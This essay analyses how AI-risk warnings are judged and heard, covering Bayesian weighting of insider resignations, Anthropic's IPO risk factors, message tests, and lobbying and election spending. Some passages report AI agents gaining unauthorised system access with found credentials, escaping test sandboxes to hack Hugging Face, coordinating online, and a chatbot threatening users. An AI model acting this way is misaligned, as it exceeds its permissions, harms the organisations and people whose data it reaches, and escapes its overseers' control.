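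The quiz is clever but doesn't show bad faith, because an honest scientist who thinks the evidence is thin would use the same words. Casper and colleagues have a stronger point about disclosure. A 2024 article calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not say which. A policymaker would want to know about these ties, and might also want to know that Krueger, on the other side, had suggested the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published.

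The comparison with tobacco fits AI only partly. Cigarette companies publicly denied what their own scientists had told them, whereas several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their products might lead to human extinction. But a company can warn of a distant danger and still say little about a present one. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outsiders couldn't weigh the company's evidence.

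Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document and report what they find. Support for such rules is a good test of whether people who say there is too little evidence are sincere, since anyone who believes that should want more.

### How much one warning should change a listener's mind

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a listener's belief in a claim. She starts with the odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. She gets her new odds by multiplying these by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

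Suppose a reader thinks some danger from AI has a 20% chance of being real. Her odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Then the founder of an AI company warns about the danger. Founders have several reasons to give such warnings, so she decides that this one is only 1.25 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds rise to 0.3125, which is a probability of about 24%.

Suppose instead that she hears an insider has resigned in protest. People who resign lose income and friends, and they seldom do it over a danger they don't believe in, so she decides that a resignation is 5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds that the danger is real rise from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of about 56%.

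The same reasoning applies to the charge that a warning is hype. If a founder would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 20%. She should go lower only if she thinks a company with a truly dangerous product would be more likely to keep quiet about it.

The 56% figure is right only if she had picked out the insider in advance, but in practice she hears about whoever resigns. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, and each has a 2.5% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 0.5% chance if it is not. The ratio of those chances is still 5 for each person, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 resigns is almost 100% if the danger is real and 99.3% if it is not. Learning that somebody resigned should therefore barely change her estimate of the danger.

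She learns much more from the number who resign, since she should expect about 25 resignations if the danger is real and about 5 if it isn't.

| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | Her belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A founder warns | 1.25 | 24% |
| An insider picked in advance resigns | 5 | 56% |
| At least one of 1,000 staff resigns | 1.007 | 20% |
| Exactly 10 of 1,000 resign | 0.018 | 0.5% |
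| Exactly 15 of 1,000 resign | 63 | 94% |

The last two rows greatly overstate how confident she could be in practice, because they assume that she knows the two rates and that staff decide independently. Several insiders spoke out within a day or two of Coxon's resignation, partly in response to him and to one another. Companies that advertise their concern about safety also attract worried applicants, who might resign in protest even if the danger were small. Even so, a listener who wants to learn from resignations needs to know how many people have left in protest and out of how many, and news stories about one brave individual rarely include those numbers.

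### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus describing what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, so the length was less unusual than Anthropic's mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

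These statements might seem especially credible because lying in them is expensive. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets buyers of a company's securities sue its directors and everyone who signed the registration statement if it contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out one it needed to include.

However, the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages companies from leaving risks out of their reports. Shareholders sue when the share price falls and they think nobody warned them. They have little reason to sue over a danger that never arrives, so listing another risk does a company little harm. Mondaq reports that companies write long lists to guard against such lawsuits, and that Paul Atkins, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has proposed moving common risks into a shared list outside companies' reports.

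Vague warnings also seem to protect companies in court. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), which drew on more than five hundred judicial opinions, found that judges were less likely to fault risk sections that were longer and less specific. The law firm Katten, however, says it is well settled that a warning any company could give offers inadequate protection. The 2018 study concerned a legal protection that does not cover a company's first share sale, though courts apply a similar, older rule there.

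The exact wording of a warning matters. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the filing's sentence about existential risk, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and then describes those concerns. The sentence would be true even if AI were perfectly safe, because people have certainly raised these concerns. It is good evidence that some Anthropic staff are worried, but the public already knew that.

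Anthropic's statements about particular events are better evidence, because they are claims about what happened that a court could find false. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

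Other passages in Anthropic's IPO filing describe the danger to humanity as a danger to the business. Ortutay quoted a warning that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus. That request seems reasonable, but a document written for investors was never likely to cover those risks in detail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cited a passage that would matter to both investors and the public, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident and that some victims might then go uncompensated.

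Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in November despite the warning, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. These investors could have believed the warning and still bought the shares, because if AI kills everyone, every other investment will be worthless too. A buyer who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have almost no financial reason to choose a different investment.

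### Whom people trust

Most people begin with how they feel about the kind of institution a speaker comes from. In a June survey of Americans (Gallup, 2026), 38% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in higher education, compared with 20% for large technology companies, 17% for newspapers and 9% for Congress. A professor therefore starts with an advantage over a technology chief executive, and both start ahead of a member of Congress.

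Surveys about AI have similar results. In a 2018 GovAI survey, half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, about the same share as for the military and more than for technology companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. That share was 21% in 2023, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, and rose to 31% in 2025 before falling. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

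In Pew's 2024 survey, 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. People who want the government to control the companies often trust neither. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found more generally that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies.

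Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that distrust of AI brands was almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries, and that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen in nearly every market it tracked.

Trust in scientists doesn't seem to make people much more or less afraid of AI. Eom and colleagues divided their respondents by how much authority they gave to science. Among those who gave it the most, 48% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% of those who gave it the least. The two groups differed much more on benefits, with 37% of the first and 18% of the second expecting large ones. Part of that difference arises because the measure of authority includes believing that science and technology are good for society. Still, people who trust scientists aren't clearly more worried than everyone else, as they should be if they had mainly absorbed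 the warnings.

These surveys mostly measure whether people expect institutions to behave well, rather than whether people believe what institutions say about danger. Somebody who distrusts AI companies might dismiss Amodei's warnings as advertising, or might reason that the danger must be serious if even the man selling the product says it could be catastrophic. A pollster could find out which reaction is more common by giving two groups the same warning, attributed to a chief executive for one group and a professor for the other.

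## Which messages and events raise public attention

Researchers who test warnings about AI have mostly varied the message rather than the speaker. Their results depend on what they measure. People who read or hear how AI might end humanity raise their estimates of that danger, but when researchers ask which message would make people act, the extinction message ranks last.

### Changing opinions

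*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, by Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, tested news articles and videos on ten groups of 50 people, who answered the same questions before and after. On average, 40% of a group became more aware, meaning they added AI to their list of three likely causes of human extinction or moved it up the list. The share ranged from 26% to 64%. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles.

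The 40% is probably too high. Georgiadis had no control group and counted the people who moved AI up the list without subtracting those who moved it down. Some people change their order for no particular reason when asked twice. The rise in the average estimate is more reliable because decreases count against it, but anyone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Georgiadis didn't test how long the effects lasted, though earlier research suggested that about half of them persist.

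*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of a Harvard audience, has similar weaknesses, and one of its two authors, Nate Soares, gave the talk. The median estimate of the risk rose by 20 points, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from broad bands such as 40–60%. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61% of the 89 people stayed in the same band. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who had known little about the subject, and by 3 among the 32 who had known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. If talks work mainly by giving people arguments they haven't heard, their effect should shrink as the arguments spread.

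### Choosing what would make people act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would move people to act. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition or getting in touch with a representative, and the one that would do least.

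Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction got a modest score. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

A message's score is the percentage of people shown it who picked it as best, minus the percentage who picked it as worst. If 1,000 people see a message, and 300 pick it as best and 200 as worst, it scores 10 percentage points. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must average zero across all the messages. Some theme has to come last, even if all six would get people to protest. The test therefore ranks the messages but can't show how many people any of them would move.

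Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance would typically shift its score by only two or three points. Wording matters more than chance. One mental-health message, about an AI that "was a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme, which was zero without it. Each theme had only three messages, so better sentences about extinction might have scored higher.

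The researchers also have a stake in the answer. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and a third works at Blue State, a campaign agency. They say openly that they want to mobilise people. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

In their test, concrete statements about risks to jobs and children did better than appeals to consensus or emotional stories. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* draws the opposite lesson about stories from an experiment with short fictional accounts. Perhaps a vivid story needs more than a single sentence to work.

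### Signing a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger test with 3,467 British adults. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* describes it as a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI. The environmental argument did best, jobs ranked much lower, and extinction came last. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction on an index of willingness to act.

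Extinction ranked last in both tests, which makes that result more convincing. The results for jobs differed, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental messages, and Americans may worry more about losing work because they have weaker protection. The top of the ranking could therefore vary by country.

The index ranks arguments by strength, and small differences in what people do could look large on it. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that the extinction argument moved one-seventh as many people as the environmental one.

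More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much stronger evidence than a stated intention to act. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that when researchers changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, behaviour changed by only 0.36. But the overall share who signed doesn't show which argument worked. If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each, and a difference of less than 7 percentage points in the share who signed could easily be chance. Signing at the end of a survey also takes much less effort than going to a meeting.

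Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned arguments, not emotions. People already inclined to protest may also be quicker to anger.

Social Change Lab has its own ties to campaigners. Its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent donor. The Fund has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centers and AI, so a finding that the environment moves people most serves the Fund's interests. The researchers preregistered their plans, which limits how far they could have adjusted the analysis to please a donor.

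### The speaker and the number who agree

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about extinction from different speakers and then measured what they did. The closest work is on agreement among experts. According to the gateway belief model, learning that experts agree leads people to raise their estimate of that agreement, then change their own beliefs, and then become more willing to support action.

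*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments that fit this model. Messages about scientific consensus strengthened people's belief that experts agree, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. Through those beliefs, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. But the messages were about AI's benefits, and hope may not help people resist a dangerous technology even if it helps them support a useful one.

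AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction, so a campaigner can't honestly tell people there is a consensus that disaster is likely. She could say that more than a third of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing that makes people worry or makes them wait for the experts to settle the question.

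Good news about AI also changes opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. The messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies, so companies as well as campaigners can use framing to change opinions.

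### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

News events reach far more people than any experiment, but their effects are harder to isolate. The best evidence would come from polls that asked the same question just before and just after an event. Such polls are rare because pollsters don't know what is coming.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Existential Risk Observatory ran its first awareness survey that December, so it had no measurement from before the release. Its second survey, in April 2023, followed the pause letter, so both ChatGPT and the letter could have contributed to the rise between the two surveys. Pew's measure of concern rose sharply only once, between December 2022 and August 2023. In those eight months, both famous letters were published and Hinton left Google, but millions of people also talked to a chatbot for the first time.

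Search data show more precisely when attention rises and falls. Trippenbach and colleagues charted worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. They soon fell back, and Britain's AI summit that November had little effect on them.

Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so it doesn't show the number of searches. Suppose one phrase peaks at 2,000 searches a week and another at 100,000. Alone on a chart, the first reaches 100, but next to the second it reaches only 2. "AI extinction" looks tiny partly because Trippenbach and colleagues plotted it beside "AI suicide". People alarmed by the statement may also have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "is AI dangerous" instead. The near-absence of searches for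 "AI regulation" is harder to explain away, since that is an obvious phrase for anyone who wanted the government to respond.

### Reports of suicides linked to chatbots

Searches for "AI suicide" jumped three times in the same period. The first jump followed reports about a Belgian man in April 2023, and the second followed reports about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, in October 2024. The third came in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death. This time searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly, which Trippenbach and colleagues treat as a by-product of the suicide coverage.

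They think the story affected people because any parent can imagine losing a child. That surely explains part of the reaction, but parents could imagine the same loss after the Florida case, when searches for regulation stayed near zero. By 2025 many more families used chatbots. State attorneys general also wrote to AI companies about children's safety in the same week as the lawsuit, which gave people a reason to connect the deaths with the law. New European Union rules for general-purpose AI took effect at the start of that month and may have produced some of the worldwide searches.

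The chart ends in September 2025, too soon to show whether the interest lasted. Overall concern didn't rise much, at least on Pew's question. The deaths seem to have changed what people wanted to know more than how worried they were about AI in general.

### The summer of escaped agents

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had taken unauthorised actions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents by 9 September in which agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test software. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that neither company knew at first. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*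 (2026) reports that researchers were especially alarmed by bots that got onto the internet and, at least once, coordinated with each other there.

Techdirt objected that "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides important issues. But an agent can do damage without any wish to rebel, as in Wiener's bottle factory example, so replacing the word doesn't address the warning.

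The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness series can't isolate the effect of these incidents, because it has no measurement between December 2025 and the latest survey.

Polling provides a better before-and-after measure for the insider warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 Americans ending on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the change about 4.

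Most people had heard the news, but few had changed their answer. This may be because the pollsters asked about AI's effect now, and someone who learns that AI might kill everyone within ten years has no reason to revise her opinion of what it is doing today. When the pollsters asked about slowing AI development, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

Other polls that month can't measure the effect of the warnings without earlier figures for the same questions. The Express Tribune presented the *Politico* poll as coming "in the wake of" industry figures' warnings, but this describes only the order of events. Some poll figures also have little room to rise after any event. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that over 90% considered it important for the country to establish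 guardrails for AI.

### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs, the economist who proposed the idea of rational ignorance, argued in a 1972 article about the environment that public attention to many problems rises and falls in five stages. He called this the issue-attention cycle, and it happens even if the problem itself stays much the same.

| Stage | What Downs described | Closest match in AI |
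|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed | Wiener, Good and most later warnings up to 2022 |
| Alarmed discovery | A dramatic event frightens people, who are confident that society can solve the problem | Spring 2023 and September 2026 |
| Realising the cost | People see that a solution would be expensive and hurt somebody's interests | Disputes over slowing down and losing the lead to China |
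| Gradual decline | People get discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue replaces this one | 2024 and early 2025 |
| Post-problem | Interest is low and occasionally revives, while institutions created earlier carry on | Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 |

People who follow the subject noticed the decline after 2023. Wilson complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that existential risk had mostly dropped out of major media, and that even the DeepSeek and Stargate announcements of January 2025 had led to little coverage of safety. By then, public attention to extinction risk had gone through one small cycle. In the autumn of 2026, it seems to have been early in a second, larger cycle, between the public's discovery of the problem and an argument about costs.

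Downs's account fits AI imperfectly. The public he described was optimistic at first, whereas many Americans seem resigned to AI whatever the government does. AI has also not become a national priority since the public discovered the issue, judging by answers to Gallup's question about the country's main problem. And most of the public hasn't had to face the cost of slowing AI. In the Reuters poll, 73% preferred developing AI safely to keeping a lead over other countries, but the question didn't include lost investment or jobs.

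Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and was no longer exciting. The first two conditions fit extinction warnings reasonably well, since AI has not yet taken over anything and many people profit from it. The third doesn't, because companies release stronger models every few months and another escaped agent could bring reporters back at any time. Data centers differ from extinction warnings because residents who blame them for their electricity bills are reminded of the problem every month.

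Downs's issue-attention cycle is easier to recognise afterwards than to use for prediction. Almost no history would contradict it, because any fall in attention can count as the fourth stage and any recovery as a revival in the fifth. A forecast would test it better. If Downs was right, attention to the risk of extinction from AI should fall over the next year or so unless something new happens, even if the danger is unchanged.

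### What to tell the public

Campaigners who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether to open with that worry. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for starting with the environment, children and livelihoods. It compares the biggest protest ever held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, with a small-town petition against a data center in Pennsylvania. The protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people and had no comparable result, while the petition got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The turnout numbers aren't a fair comparison, since signing a petition is easier than crossing a city to march.

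The essay's other evidence is less reliable. According to the essay, the Seismic Foundation's surveys found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe such concern as steady at around 60%. Unless the questions differed, at least one of these accounts must be wrong.

Supporters of this approach expect laws against familiar harms to help with unfamiliar ones. In Britain, publicity about the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the content she saw. A law that made chatbot companies test their products and report accidents could be extended to more dangerous systems. The essay acknowledges that this overlap between familiar and unfamiliar harms is its least proven claim. Trippenbach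 and colleagues warn that campaigns could get no further than parental controls for chatbots, which would do nothing about an agent escaping from a laboratory.

People who favor stating the extinction risk plainly reply that the public can't demand protection from a danger nobody has told them about. They can cite the increases in Georgiadis's surveys and at Harvard, and the growth in unprompted awareness. They also make the moral argument that people have a right to know. The Observatory gave this reply to a reader of Georgiadis's results who said she didn't want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare". The person who wrote the reply had sometimes found the subject stressful but had never regretted learning about it.

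Hiding the main reason for a campaign also carries a practical risk. Suppose an activist who fears superintelligence persuades a town to reject a data center because of its water use. If the company switches to a cooling system that uses almost no water, her allies no longer have a reason to support her. If she had told them about her fear of superintelligence, some might have joined her anyway, and the rest would at least have known what she wanted.

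Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Georgiadis and the Harvard survey measured beliefs, while Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. An extinction message can raise awareness but do little to get people to attend a town hall. The evidence for starting with familiar harms is somewhat stronger on action, because it includes a randomised trial. But the message tests were done by March 2026, before the summer's disclosures about agents. If people ignored extinction because they couldn't picture it, the messages might rank differently today.

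Some newer research favours combining messages about present and future dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. The most persuasive story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with men and women, conservatives and liberals. Focus groups are small, and people who react well to a message may not act on it, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that people can take in one kind of danger without losing interest in the other.

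The best message may also depend on the audience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, a campaign group, with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures by warning them of catastrophe. ControlAI did this with a team of three and no mass movement.

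## Who is heard by governments, and when voters count

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies are more likely to get their way on issues few voters care about. His main cases were the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Hardly any voters cared about these rules, so politicians gained nothing by mastering them and left the details to people who already understood them, mostly company managers. Culpepper called this quiet politics. Managers won through skilled lobbying and because legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise. Executive pay, by contrast, angered many voters, so politicians had a reason to overrule the managers, and the managers' advantage shrank.

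Culpepper's theory seems to fit AI, which is technical and which few voters rank among their main concerns. The theory predicts that officials heard mostly from organised groups while AI ranked low, and that the industry's money and access will bring it less influence once voters care about AI.

### Witnesses at Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified. According to the list in her appendix, 13 of them had current or past ties to the technology industry, three more came from the media business, and none came from a trade union. In the text, she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which doesn't match the list.

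Eight of the 13 witnesses represented companies. The other five were Bengio, Margaret Mitchell, the AI critic Gary Marcus, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff. All five were known for criticising the industry or warning about its products, and two of the company witnesses, Altman and Amodei, also warned of serious harm. So the senators heard plenty of warnings, but much less from people who study what AI does to workers or welfare claimants.

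Leach found that senators and industry witnesses shared three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it promote American values. The belief that nobody can stop AI did the most to weaken the warnings. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Bengio and Russell, the first two names on the pause letter, testified that day. Hinton was later invited to speak to the European Union's leaders, but such invitations don't give scientists any say over which remedies their hosts will consider.

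Leach argues that senators took these ideas from the industry, but her quotations can't establish that. For example, she quotes both Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of Nvidia using the image of a genie that can't be put back in the bottle, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Booker may still have got the idea from the industry, though the phrase is common enough that he could have used it without that influence.

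### Comments on federal rules

Federal agencies write many of the detailed rules that put American laws into effect. They generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before making the rule final. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that outsiders can't match.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

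This counts against information capture, at least in written comments. But trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave it to their associations to make arguments that cite sources. Companies may also have less need to cite anything, because they can describe their own products from direct knowledge and lobby officials in person. Tran and colleagues point out that companies call for evidence-based policy while supplying little evidence themselves, and connect this to the charge that such calls are a way to delay regulation.

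The study largely leaves out ordinary people. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 of their initial 13,698 comments (76%) for being under two pages long, and individuals had written about 80% of those. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns. They made both cuts because earlier work had found that short comments rarely contain much substance and that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. The remaining 2,664 comments are a poor guide to what the public wrote, but they are a fair sample of what agencies take seriously if officials also discount short comments and mass campaigns.

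Citing more evidence may not bring more influence. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

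### Consultations in Australia and Colombia

Other governments have asked the public about AI, with similar results. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions (about one for every 52,000 people), Colombia 73 (about one for every 700,000) and the United States 326 (about one for every million).

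Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its plan for the ethical use of AI. The ministry first mentioned the consultation on social media five days before the deadline, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. Six days after the deadline, the ministry published a final version with the same structure and content. It said comments had improved the plan but didn't mark any changes.

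Australia made much more effort to consult the public. Its industry department published a discussion paper in June 2023, took submissions for two months, and held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Of the 447 submissions it made public, 161 came from individuals and 106 from firms. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may have encouraged people to take part. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government program that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients.

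In its January 2024 response, the Australian government set out what people had said and what it planned to do, and answered suggestions from the American software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous person, among others. It also created a temporary group of experts, which lasted until that September, to help design safeguards.

Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which at least created the expert group that submissions had asked for. The American case is also less clear than they suggest. That consultation concerned AI models that anyone can download, and many anonymous commenters wanted them to stay freely available. In its July 2024 report, the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. It didn't explain how the comments had affected its advice, so it's unclear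 whether they persuaded the agency or it already agreed with them.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) called "arguably the strictest AI regulation". The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The bill went through ten major revisions and passed both houses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky,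 and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom's veto is what Culpepper would predict. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for almost another year, so not many voters were likely to punish him for it. But some of the companies that objected to the bill were among the largest in his state.

The legislature's vote is harder to explain, because voters were paying just as little attention to legislators, who still passed the bill over the industry's objections. Perhaps they did so because the bill's supporters were organised too, with campaign groups working for it in Sacramento. Opponents of a bill also need to win only once, and the governor's decision was their last chance.

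Eminent experts had told Newsom to veto SB 1047, so the veto does not show that he ignored experts. Some critics objected to the bill's whole approach. A writer in The Dispatch called the bill a great example of states regulating AI instead of going to court when something bad happens.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then the suicides linked to chatbots had brought AI regulation into the news, which fits the theory. But Wiener had also removed much of what companies disliked, which may have mattered more.

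### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 are a better test because the industry spent heavily while the public was paying attention. Most of its money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs had spent $43.3 million by mid-July, according to WYSU (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

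Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the $80 million came from Anthropic. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans. Meta set up two super PACs of its own for state elections, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

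Researchers collected more than 175 ads paid for with AI money, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that most of them didn't discuss AI. One explanation, from Culpepper's theory, is that an industry fighting regulation does better when voters aren't thinking about it. A simpler one is that consultants chose the subjects most likely to win votes.

The table shows some of the races that attracted AI money. It combines figures from Stan with figures from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, by the technology writer Molly White (2026).

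| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
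| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

The New York primary in June was the first race in which the two sides fought each other directly. Leading the Future attacked Bores because he had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his attackers. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on new data centers. The attacks may also have helped make Bores a serious candidate, since he had been polling in single digits before they began.

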